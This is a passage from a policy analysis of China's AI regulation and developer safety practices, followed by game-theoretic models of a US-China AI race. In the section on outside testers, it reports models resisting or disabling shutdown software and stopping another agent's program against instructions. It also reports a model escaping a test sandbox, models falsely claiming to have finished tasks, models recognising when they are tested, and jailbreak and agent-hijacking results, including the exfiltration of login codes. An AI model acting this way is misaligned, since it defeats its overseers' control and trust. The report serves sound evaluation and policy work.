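The announcement set a direction but was not a draft law, and officials had made similar promises all year. In March the justice minister spoke of speeding up research on AI legislation. In May a vice-minister of justice listed a comprehensive AI law among the year's priorities, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). The planning agency promised faster progress in July, according to the technology site ITHome (2026), and repeated the promise in November.

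The legal profession has not agreed on what a unified AI law should contain. By April 2026 three groups of scholars had published model laws. Nanjing University's is 13 pages, about half the length of the others, and leaves the detail to later regulations. It would ban some uses outright, such as manipulating minors, and would treat AI in courts, hiring and health care as high-risk. Concordia AI noted two state media articles from April arguing that conditions were not yet right for a unified law, because it would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. A short law of principles seems more likely, and it would require little of developers until the detailed regulations were issued.

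In late November the National Data Administration published draft opinions on data for AI, which etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026) summarises. AI companies would have to take reasonable measures against output that endangers national security, infringes privacy or copyright, or departs from mainstream values. Companies that had done so could cite those measures to reduce their liability. The draft is more favourable to industry than the 2023 measures, but it also mainly addresses what models produce.

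### China, California and the EU compared

The table compares China's rules with California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. "Binding" means a company can face a legal penalty for not complying. "Voluntary" covers official guidance and codes that companies may choose not to follow, and "absent" means no official rule or code addresses the point directly.

| | China | California (SB 53) | European Union |
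|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for catastrophic misuse | Voluntary; the required tests cover content | Binding on large developers, which choose their own tests | Binding for models with systemic risk |
| Loss of control | Voluntary; a mandatory standard for agents is in preparation | Binding on large developers, as part of the same framework | Binding for models with systemic risk; the voluntary code fills in the detail |
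| Incident reporting | Binding for cybersecurity incidents and illegal content; voluntary for other AI failures | Binding, within 15 days | Binding for models with systemic risk |
| Outside evaluators | Voluntary; the regulator's compulsory review covers content | Absent; developers only disclose whether they used any | Voluntary, under the code |
| Internal use before release | Absent, apart from the binding ethics review of projects | Binding on large developers, which send the state regular summaries | Voluntary, under the code |
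| Open-weight release | Voluntary; a public service in China that uses the weights must register | Binding, with the same duties as other releases | Binding for models with systemic risk |

California's entries in the first two rows are based on the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons and models that evade their developer's control. The state sets no minimum standard for the frameworks that developers publish, so a developer could comply with weak tests if it described them honestly.

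The EU requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risk, and its voluntary code explains how. METR (2025) wrote a sample company framework based on the code. The framework covers cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it applies both to models a developer sells and to those it only uses itself. According to the wording quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), companies that sign the code also agree to decide whether to develop, release or use a model based on whether its systemic risks are acceptable.

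China's closest equivalent to outside evaluation is a benchmark run by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) says the academy works with an industry alliance to recruit companies. One of the 2026 tests concerns how autonomously AI can write code. According to The Standard, China has not proposed the kind of embedded evaluators Amodei wants.

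The rules are least settled for open-weight models. China's 2023 measures cover services, and downloadable model weights may not count as one. In October 2026, Beijing introduced new export controls on AI, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* described in a headline as "not the end of open weight".

### Heavier rules, or rules about something else?

Sheehan thinks Chinese developers have faced more regulation than American ones. An American company can release a chatbot without federal approval, while a Chinese company must register its chatbot first and then keep following rules on labels, data and the chatbot's answers.

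Sheehan compares China with US federal policy, but the largest American developers must also follow California law. The state's SB 53 requires more than China's 2023 measures do for models that developers have trained but not released.

Wong and Fedasiuk, both at the American Enterprise Institute, accept that the burden is real but argue that Beijing has viewed model safety "first and foremost through the lens of regime security". The content rules affect a model even after its weights are released. When researchers remove the filters from a downloaded DeepSeek model, its answers still reflect the political content of its training data. No Chinese rule requires developers to build in equally lasting protection against use in weapons research.

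Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, finds that Chinese companies worry more about breaking rules on politically sensitive content than about passing a future capability threshold. A breach can put them out of business, while passing a threshold has no legal consequence. Lee also writes that the officials who care most about frontier risk work in weaker institutions than the security and industrial ministries. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, began a September essay on AI risks with political security and fabricated videos of leaders. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that CAICT has ranked loss of control over highly general AI as a medium-to-low priority.

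This second reading is more accurate for comparing safety rules across countries, because a rule can burden a company heavily without reducing the danger in question. But it describes the rules as they stand, and Chinese rules change quickly. The chatbot assessment went from a new regulation to a detailed test within about six months, and to a national standard the following year. The CAC already has a registry, a pass mark and staff who know the companies, and it could add questions about pathogens or shutdown to a test that developers already take. The mandatory agent standard will show whether the CAC intends to. If companies have to meet that standard before release, China will have a binding rule on loss of control.

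Even then, the rule would cover only release. China has no binding limit on how much compute a company may spend on improving its models, or on how far AI may automate its research. The ethics committees could hold up a single project, but the company appoints them. National policy promotes faster adoption of AI, with a target of more than 90% use of AI agents and new smart devices by 2030.

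## Would Chinese developers and Beijing accept an equivalent limit?

A limit on the pace of AI development in China would have to come from the developers themselves or from a new government decision. Developers want users, chips and a lead over their domestic rivals, while Beijing wants AI used throughout the economy and kept under the Communist Party's control. Because these goals differ, a developer might voluntarily accept a limit that Beijing has not ordered, or evade one that it has.

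### What the laboratories have promised

Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, was the only Chinese company among the first signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, according to Lee. Signatories voluntarily pledged to define intolerable risks in advance, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Other Chinese companies later joined a domestic pledge organised by an industry alliance. Lee adds that DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results.

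Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits five companies with fuller safety frameworks, none of them Chinese. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, has written a framework with "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous capabilities, but the framework does not bind the companies that train China's leading models. The index also criticizes the five companies because their frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits, and because Anthropic has weakened its earlier commitments to pause. A Chinese company that copied these frameworks would accept a fairly loose limit.

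Most Chinese models have been released without a safety report. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a column on Chinese developers, cites an analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026, of which only 3.6%, about 31, came with a safety report. Concordia AI counted companies instead and found that five of China's ten leading AI firms reported safety evaluation results between June 2025 and May 2026, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*. The figures are compatible because a company that reports results for only one of its models still counts in Concordia's total.

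The leading Chinese companies changed how they train, evaluate and release models in autumn 2026. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, which Thorbecke describes as the first from a major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks. Tencent also filtered material on exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing out of the training data, according to The Standard's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages after security reviews, and Alibaba kept the stronger version of its latest flagship closed.

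Tencent will lose some users to other models, because security professionals use the skills it filtered out. Alibaba's decision is harder to interpret, since a company can more easily charge for a model that nobody can download. All of these steps restrict what a model can do or who can obtain it, but none of them slows the training of the next one.

### What outside testers found

In autumn 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, wording requests to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents running on that DeepSeek model were 12 times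 more likely than those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In one such test, DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out users' two-factor login codes in 37% of runs, compared with 4% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*.

The gap is very large, but the comparison has weaknesses. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI also ran DeepSeek's models from their weights. Three of the four American models, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4, are available only as online services, where the developer can add filters. The test is therefore a good guide to what a criminal could do with DeepSeek's weights, but a poorer one to how carefully each company trained its model.

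DeepSeek has since paid Concordia AI, a Chinese group, to examine V4 Pro and promised not to change or block the findings, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*. The tests covered five areas of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and loss of control. Concordia found the August version substantially safer than the April one, with only a limited ability to copy itself or deceive its developers. In some cases the model still resisted attempts to shut it down, and skilled users could bypass its safeguards, according to dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026).

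Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash without the company's money or help, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow shutdown, the figure fell to 2%, but everyone who builds an agent on the model has to know to include that instruction. In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

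Both groups may have underestimated the problem, because a model that behaves better when it detects a test will fail more often in ordinary use. Fangcun cautioned that the model often appeared to recognise when it was being tested, and researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai found the same ability in leading Chinese and Western models.

The evidence on other Chinese developers is less systematic. Besides Kimi K3's escape from a British test sandbox, there is a case described in Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*, in which researchers got Moonshot's Kimi agents to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons. It says Moonshot then conducted a review. It also reports that models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek have falsely claimed to finish tasks and tried to get round restrictions in controlled experiments. Z.ai worked with Concordia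 in September to examine the risks of its open-weight models.

A lack of money limits how much of this testing will continue. Independent AI safety work in China has almost no funding, partly because of the country's rules on philanthropy, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*. Some safety groups now sell their services instead, and a tester that depends on developers' fees has a reason to go easy on them. Fangcun's test is valuable because it was unpaid. The state did not treat the test as an attack on a national champion. *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, in the state newspaper Global Times, reported both the improvements and the failures, and quoted Fangcun's chief executive calling the failures common problems of large models.

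### Why a laboratory would not slow down by itself

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has argued frankly against slowing down. Asked in September about American safety fears, he told reporters that Chinese developers might be unable to perceive the risks American companies describe and "may need to speed up their pace" until they can, according to The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*. He also wanted to balance development with risk management. Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of equipment for training advanced models, so it would profit from faster development, though it already cannot make enough to meet demand.

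Xu's argument would be stronger if Chinese models had shown no worrying behaviour so far. Kimi K3's escape and Fangcun's shutdown tests suggest that some of the risks are already visible at China's current level. Developers can also learn from OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack without repeating it. DeepSeek's own researchers seem to need no convincing. A recent paper, with the company's founder Liang Wenfeng among its authors, describes agents' behaviour as potentially "untrustworthy", according to Thorbecke, in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

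The disagreement is partly about timing. Chinese companies are also working on recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build better AI. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) explains that, because they have limited compute and slower progress, they believe they are a long way from the point where it might run out of control. For a company that believes this, accepting a limit would mean losing ground to competitors to avert a danger it does not expect soon. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* likewise finds that more and more Chinese scientists see self-improvement as a promising route to human-level AI, but do not picture the rapid, software-driven explosion in AI capabilities that worries Silicon Valley.

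That belief could change quickly. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Its co-founder Tang Jie has said that making self-improvement safe will require international cooperation. Thorbecke also cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that China is further along than many Westerners realise, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for the work. If Qian is right, Chinese laboratories could reach the stage that alarms Amodei sooner than Chan's account implies.

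China's chip shortage also affects which limits its companies would consider equal. Under one of the AI Futures Project's options, a developer could spend only about 5% of its compute on making models more capable. A Chinese company with a fifth of its American rival's chips would have a fifth of the rival's compute for that work, so applying the same percentage to both would preserve the American advantage. Chinese developers could fairly argue that the chip shortage already slows them.

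Chinese developers also compete with each other. Thorbecke reports that Bloomberg Intelligence counts nearly 1,000 large language models in China. Most are far from the frontier, but a leading laboratory that slowed alone could lose customers to another Chinese company before it lost any to an American one. The laboratories would need a rule that binds all of them, and only Beijing could impose it.

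Chinese developers have another reason to avoid restrictions, because their open-weight models attract users who want to modify them freely. About 70% of derivative models on Hugging Face, which people make by adapting existing models, now start from a Chinese one, according to the notes to the Trivium China Podcast. After the July attack, Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful, according to a Reuters report on Channel NewsAsia. A Chinese developer that adopted American safeguards would lose some of its appeal to these users.

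### What Beijing rejects and what it fears

Chinese officials responded to Amodei's essay with hostility. China Daily, a state newspaper, called the American executives' appeals a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, and the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke of fearmongering. Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, objected more calmly, arguing that governance should not become a tool for locking in an existing technological advantage (Chen 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*).

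Amodei's condition that Beijing must not overtake the United States supports that reading, because a Chinese official who accepted the plan would be accepting second place. Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia, quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), says China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms. Trump did not want a slowdown either, and neither government agreed to one when Xi visited Washington in September.

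Xi has nevertheless said repeatedly that AI must stay under human control, and China's official account of the November meeting with Trump said the same. Lee asks whose control Xi means. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so Xi could mean that developers must be able to control their models or that the Party must be able to censor the public.

A November essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. Dnoticias.pt attributed the warning to the Chinese government, which may be an overstatement, because some readers take the essay as the journal's own view. The essay does not call for slowing AI development.

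Kendra Schaefer, head of technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, offers a way to reconcile these positions. Schaefer argues on the Trivium China Podcast that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept the premise that its own progress is the problem. Consistent with this, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, posed serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security at home.

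Schaefer thinks Beijing could accept duties that make Chinese AI easier to control, such as mandatory tests of whether agents obey a shutdown order, but would resist a rule that kept Chinese companies from catching up. NDTV reports that officials have already drafted a cybercrime law that would impose duties of the first kind, requiring companies to monitor their models and stop people from using them to write malicious code.

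Beijing's confidence in its own power is another obstacle. According to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), the authorities would probably respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, imposing an internet blackout and detaining those responsible. That might work against a service running in a Chinese data centre, but it would do little about copies of a Chinese open-weight model on servers abroad.

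Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about open-weight releases. Based on China's handling of Covid-19, however, Schaefer expects officials to cut off access rather than share what happened. Foreign governments might then see Chinese developers suddenly restrict their models and not know why.

### Could Beijing make its companies comply?

Beijing can stop a prominent company quickly. In 2023 Chinese companies delayed chatbot launches for months while the Cyberspace Administration of China finished its rules on generative AI. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market debut of the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised China's financial regulation.

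Beijing's enforcement record is worse where companies can hide what they do or local officials benefit from it. In 2023, security researchers reported that the shopping app Pinduoduo was exploiting flaws in Android phones to collect users' data, and Google suspended it from its app store. Chinese regulators had not publicly warned about the problem. During the clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until the central government sent its own inspectors.

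China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining is a closer parallel to a limit on compute, because mining also takes place in buildings full of specialised chips. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that the country's share of world mining fell to almost nothing that summer, then recovered to about a fifth within months as miners operated in secret.

A limit on frontier training would in some ways be easier to enforce than the mining ban, because only a few companies can train such models, the CAC already knows them, and the largest training runs need many thousands of chips working together. But inspectors can't tell from outside a data centre whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to improve the next model. Enforcing a cap on research compute would require access to company records and engineers who understand them, and the CAC's experience is mostly in checking content.

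The government is also divided. According to Lee, the CAC and the state security ministry favor control, while the economic planning agency and the industry ministry favor speed. Local officials want to build computing infrastructure and show that people are adopting AI. The CAC would struggle to enforce a pace limit against all of them without clear orders from Xi. China's electricity regulator, set up in 2003, had a similar problem. The planning agency kept the power to set prices, and the government abolished the regulator in 2013.

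With Xi's backing, the state could probably make the leading laboratories obey a limit. It could also secretly exempt them if priorities changed, because Chinese regulators and courts answer to the Party. Strong Chinese enforcement would therefore not be enough to reassure Washington.

### What conduct would show that developers felt bound

Promises are easy to make, so a developer's sacrifices are better evidence of whether it would accept a limit. A laboratory that felt bound would publish a danger threshold before testing a model and hold the model back if it crossed the threshold, even while a Chinese rival released an equivalent. Tencent and Moonshot have given up some cyber capability, but a company can remove one skill without delaying a release.

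Concordia published its findings on V4 Pro in November, three months after DeepSeek released the version Concordia found safer. Fangcun ran its tests through DeepSeek's public service, as any customer could. Such reports can help DeepSeek improve its next model, but a test that delayed a release would be much stronger evidence of a limit.

The clearest sign that Beijing accepts an equivalent limit would be a penalty unrelated to politics, such as the Cyberspace Administration of China refusing to register an agent because it disabled its shutdown software. The mandatory standard for agents, once finished, could give officials grounds to refuse.

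A slower pace of development would be the hardest sign to interpret. Longer gaps between models, or a shift of chips from research to serving customers, could mean a laboratory had accepted a limit or was short of chips. Observers could tell the difference only if the laboratory kept to the slower schedule after it had enough chips to go faster.

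## Why might two countries race even if both would prefer to slow down?

Neither Washington nor Beijing will accept a slowdown that leaves the other ahead, but each might still prefer that both slow down. Each might press on anyway because it expects the other to do so. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when that happens and whether a rule in one country would help.

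### A game with two countries

Suppose two countries each decide whether to slow AI development or to race, without seeing the other's decision. A country that races alone gets the full value of winning, W, and two countries that make the same choice each get W/2. Racing can also cause a catastrophe, such as a loss of control over AI, which reduces each country's payoff by C no matter who started it. The chance of catastrophe is zero if both slow, q if one races and p if both do.

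If both countries slow down, each gets W/2. If only one races, it can expect W − qC, and the other can expect −qC because it runs the same risk with no chance of the prize. If both race, each can expect W/2 − pC.

Let W be 100, q be 0.10 and p be 0.15. The table shows what a country can expect at two levels of harm from a catastrophe.

| The country's choice | Rival slows, C = 400 | Rival races, C = 400 | Rival slows, C = 600 | Rival races, C = 600 |
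|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 50 | −40 | 50 | −60 |
| Race | 60 | −10 | 40 | −40 |

When a catastrophe means a loss of 400, racing gives each country a higher expected payoff whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and expect −10 each, although each would get 50 if both slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the American research organisation RAND, devised in 1950 (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*).

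When the loss from a catastrophe is 600, slowing is best if the rival slows (a payoff of 50 against 40), and racing is best if the rival races (−40 against −60). Each country therefore does best by matching the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Both countries prefer mutual slowing to mutual racing, but both outcomes are stable because neither country gains by switching alone.

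The numbers are arbitrary, but they show how the game changes as C, the harm from a catastrophe, rises. A country that races against a slowing rival gains half the prize and takes on an expected loss of qC, so it stops wanting to race once C exceeds W/(2q), which is 500 here. Joining a race that the rival has already started adds five percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, and that added risk outweighs half the prize once C exceeds 1,000. A country that believed C was that high would slow down alone, without any promise from its rival.

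### What a one-sided rule changes

Suppose one country passes a law that slows its own developers. In the prisoner's dilemma, its rival expects a payoff of 60 from racing and 50 from slowing down too, so it races. The law lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 10%, which benefits everyone, but the country that passed it expects −40 instead of the −10 it would get if both raced. Assuring the rival that the law will last doesn't help, because the rival still does better by racing. Only a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty of more than 10 for racing alone, would alter its choice.

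Repeating the choice can create that penalty. If the two countries faced the same choice every year, a country that broke ranks would gain 10 once and then lose 60 every year after its rival responded. But Abraham and colleagues point out that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human cognitive work, would arrive only once. The threat of punishment is weak if a country that breaks ranks might reach AGI before its rival can respond. In their repeated version of the game, cooperation becomes harder to sustain as the chance of reaching AGI in any one round rises.

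In the stag hunt, the same law could succeed. A rival that believes the law will last expects 50 from slowing and 40 from racing, so it slows. The law fails if the rival doubts it, and the rival may have good reason to, since Congress could repeal the law or a company could evade it. With these numbers, a country should slow only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to slow. If each government puts the chance at one half, both will race, even though both would prefer that neither did.

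Assurance can therefore solve a stag hunt without penalties if it makes each side more than two-thirds sure that the other will slow down. Fear of defeat makes this harder. If being left behind lowered a country's payoff by another 50 on top of the lost prize, the game would still be a stag hunt, but each side would have to be 87.5% sure. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists the belief that a rival is racing, or soon will be, among the four main assumptions behind the case for racing. In a stag hunt, a country that holds this belief may race, and so lead its rival to race too.

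### Is the AI race a dilemma or a problem of trust?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, a "trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma". They argue that a technology powerful enough to justify a race would also make the race extremely dangerous, by raising the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI. In the game above, a high W therefore tends to come with a high C.

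*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely doom must be for the race to become a stag hunt. It assumes that neither side gains anything if both refrain from building superintelligence, and that a side that builds alone either wins or causes doom. If doom is as bad as winning is good, the chance of doom must exceed 50%. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%. One reader objected that, for an individual leader, winning could mean escaping death from old age, which makes winning much more valuable. The essay's author thought this might matter to the heads of AI companies, but not to government officials.

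Abraham and colleagues reach a similar condition for two countries. If racing alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%, and coming first is worth 100 more than coming second, the expected gain is 30. Restraint by both sides is stable only if the shared loss from racing is above 30. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, also finds that adding cumulative risks could create conditions for cooperation.

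*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that players race however large the catastrophe is. A two-country game shows one way this can happen. If a second racer adds nothing to the danger, a country facing a racing rival has the same expected loss from catastrophe whether it races or not, so it races for its share of the prize. Mutual slowing can still be stable in that case, because a country that raced alone would create the whole risk by itself. A larger catastrophe makes an agreement to slow down easier to keep, but it may do nothing to get two countries out of a race they have already begun.

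### How much safety would a racer give up?

Developers who race can still choose how carefully to do it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice, and much of the later work starts from its model. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI works as intended with 80% probability and causes a disaster otherwise. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

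Under the paper's formula, two teams with maximum enmity each choose a safety level of 0.5 if their capabilities vary over the same range as their safety levels and neither team knows its own or the other's capability. The chance of disaster is then 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, both choose complete safety and the risk disappears.

Surprisingly, the chance of disaster in the paper's model rises from a half to two-thirds if the two hostile teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader who can see a close follower cuts safety to stay in front. Only a leader with a large margin can be careful and still stay in front. This agrees with Amodei's argument that an American lead gives companies room to slow down. But the teams choose once and cannot respond to each other, so the paper is a poor guide to what a government learns from watching a rival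 over several years.

### When the leader pauses and the follower sprints

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in each country's own interest. The preprint comes from KU Leuven in Belgium and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium. The model has four parameters: the capability gap between leader and follower, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the AI, and uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. A safe win is worth 1, and the harm from losing control can be greater than 1. The model assumes that pausing carries no risk and that a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of catastrophe. The 15% is a judgement based on expert surveys, which vary widely.

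The table shows the levels of harm from losing control at which each of the model's four outcomes occurs. They are calculated from the preprint's formulas, with the winner's advantage at its maximum and uncertainty low (0.1). "Clear lead" means a gap of 0.2 on the preprint's abstract scale, which gives the leader an 88% chance of winning if both countries make the same choice.

| Outcome | What the countries do | Cost when the countries are level | Cost when one has a clear lead |
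|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause if each expects the other to; otherwise both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma, and Trust is the stag hunt. Subversion requires unequal players. The leader gives up little by pausing, because it is likely to win even at a careful pace. The follower has a reason to sprint while the leader pauses, because that raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

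Subversion turns into a joint pause if the follower comes to see a loss of control as harmful enough, above 3.6 in this example. A smaller winner's advantage has the same effect. If the harm is 2.5, the follower stops sprinting when the winner's advantage falls below about 0.77. But with the harm still at 2.5, the leader starts racing again if its lead shrinks from 0.2 to about 0.15.

Widening the lead doesn't stop the follower, and it slightly raises the cost at which the follower would pause, from 3.6 to 3.9 if the gap grows to 0.3. A follower with little chance of winning also has little chance of causing the catastrophe, so it has less to lose by being reckless. In a column for The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha applies this to Amodei's September essay, calling it a "Subversion document" because it assumes that China will not stop and relies on chip controls to hold it back. Sinha notes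 that the essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence about sharing incident data with Beijing. The criticism fits the formulas, but chip controls still serve a purpose in them, since a wide lead allows the leader to keep pausing.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for the idea that the country behind will rush to catch up, since players who fell behind were driven to unsafe development. In each round of its game, unsafe development earned more points whatever the other player did. Over the whole race, two safe players could expect 59 points each. Two unsafe players could expect 68 each before accounting for the accumulated risk of losing everything, so unsafe play was worse for both once that risk passed about 13%. A game played for points is weak evidence about governments, but it suggests that being behind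 can matter as much as the size of the danger.

The preprint's "pause" works more like slow, perfectly safe development than like a moratorium, a weakness its title obscures. In its formulas, a country that pauses can still win the race. Real developers can't eliminate the risk by slowing down, and halting completely would also mean giving up the prize. Subversion also doesn't describe the present, since American companies have not paused. The current race looks more like Preemption, or like Trust between countries that don't trust each other.

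### Governments and companies have different stakes

Abraham and colleagues assume that governments steer their countries' choices, but in the United States the companies decide how fast to go. A company also has less to lose than its country does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that would lose only their future profits in a disaster, and notes that companies would find it easier to slow down if they counted the losses to society. Sinha makes the same point about the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents harmed another company rather than OpenAI's own customers, so unhappy customers would not make OpenAI pay for the damage.

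Suppose two American companies each count a catastrophe as a loss of 400, while their government counts it as a loss of 600. The companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, so each will race even if both would welcome a joint slowdown. A law that binds both companies ends that dilemma, which helps explain why Amodei and Altman could call for pacing while their companies kept building. But the law doesn't determine whether the American and Chinese governments race each other.

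Roussel and colleagues point out that American presidents face an election every four years, so a policy that serves the country over decades may lose to one that brings benefits sooner. A president might believe that a slowdown would certainly hurt them politically now, while any benefit would be uncertain and go to a successor.

### A follower may depend on the leader

In the worked game, either country can take the whole prize by racing alone. That may not be true of a follower that distils the leader's models, as Chinese developers do, though how much of their progress depends on distillation is disputed.

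Suppose that racing against a slowed United States is worth only 80 to China, because there are fewer new American models to learn from. With a catastrophe cost of 400, China can now expect 40 by racing and 50 by slowing, so it prefers to slow, although the same cost produced a prisoner's dilemma before. The break-even value is 90, so even a fairly modest dependence on American models is enough to make China prefer slowing. The United States, as the leader, has no such reason to slow and would still race if left to choose, but a domestic law can prevent it. In this case a one-sided rule would slow both countries if the United States adopted it, but not if China did.

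The effect would weaken if the follower learned to advance without the leader. A long American slowdown would give Chinese laboratories time and motive to develop their own methods. Abraham and colleagues say their model omits the advantages of coming second, and that including them could change each country's strategy.

### Beliefs about the prize and the danger

Governments act on what they believe the prize (W) and the cost of a catastrophe (C) to be, and small changes in belief can change the game. If the prize is worth 100, a catastrophe costs 400, and a lone racer has a 10% chance of causing one, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. It becomes a stag hunt if both countries think the prize is worth less than 80, or if they put that chance above 12.5%.

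Many American officials think a lead in AI would be extremely valuable. According to Sinha, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. Anthropic has argued that whoever controls a new model could quickly deploy its military capabilities. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions the assumption that such capabilities would spread almost at once. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, adds that one country could have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and trained engineers. Drones need minerals, factories and supply lines, which a better model does not provide.

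Leads may also be short. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and argues that it makes no sense to give up safety for such a brief advantage. Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month average lead is compatible with this, because the leading country can lose each advantage quickly and still stay ahead by producing new ones. The argument that short leads make winning less valuable is strong for today's products, but it is weaker if AI soon does most AI research, because a lead of a few months could then be worth much more.

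Roussel and colleagues argue that concern about the cost of a catastrophe is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. Most of their evidence is Western, but in Subversion the follower's belief has to change. The *Qiushi* essay and TC260's third framework are more relevant, since they suggest that concern is growing in China too.

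Both countries have to change their minds for the race to end. If one puts the harm from an AI disaster at 600 and the other at 400, the less worried country races whatever the other does. The more worried country then expects a payoff of −40 if it races and −60 if it slows down, so it races too. Persuading only Americans that AI is dangerous would therefore not end this race. Showing Chinese officials evidence of incidents such as the Hugging Face attack might do more.

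A country's beliefs about its rival's progress can also make matters worse. Bauschard cites a warning by FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before the advantage became lasting. The two-country game doesn't include moves like these, so it may understate the danger of convincing a rival that the prize is enormous and that the other side is close to winning it.

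### Moves the other side cannot see

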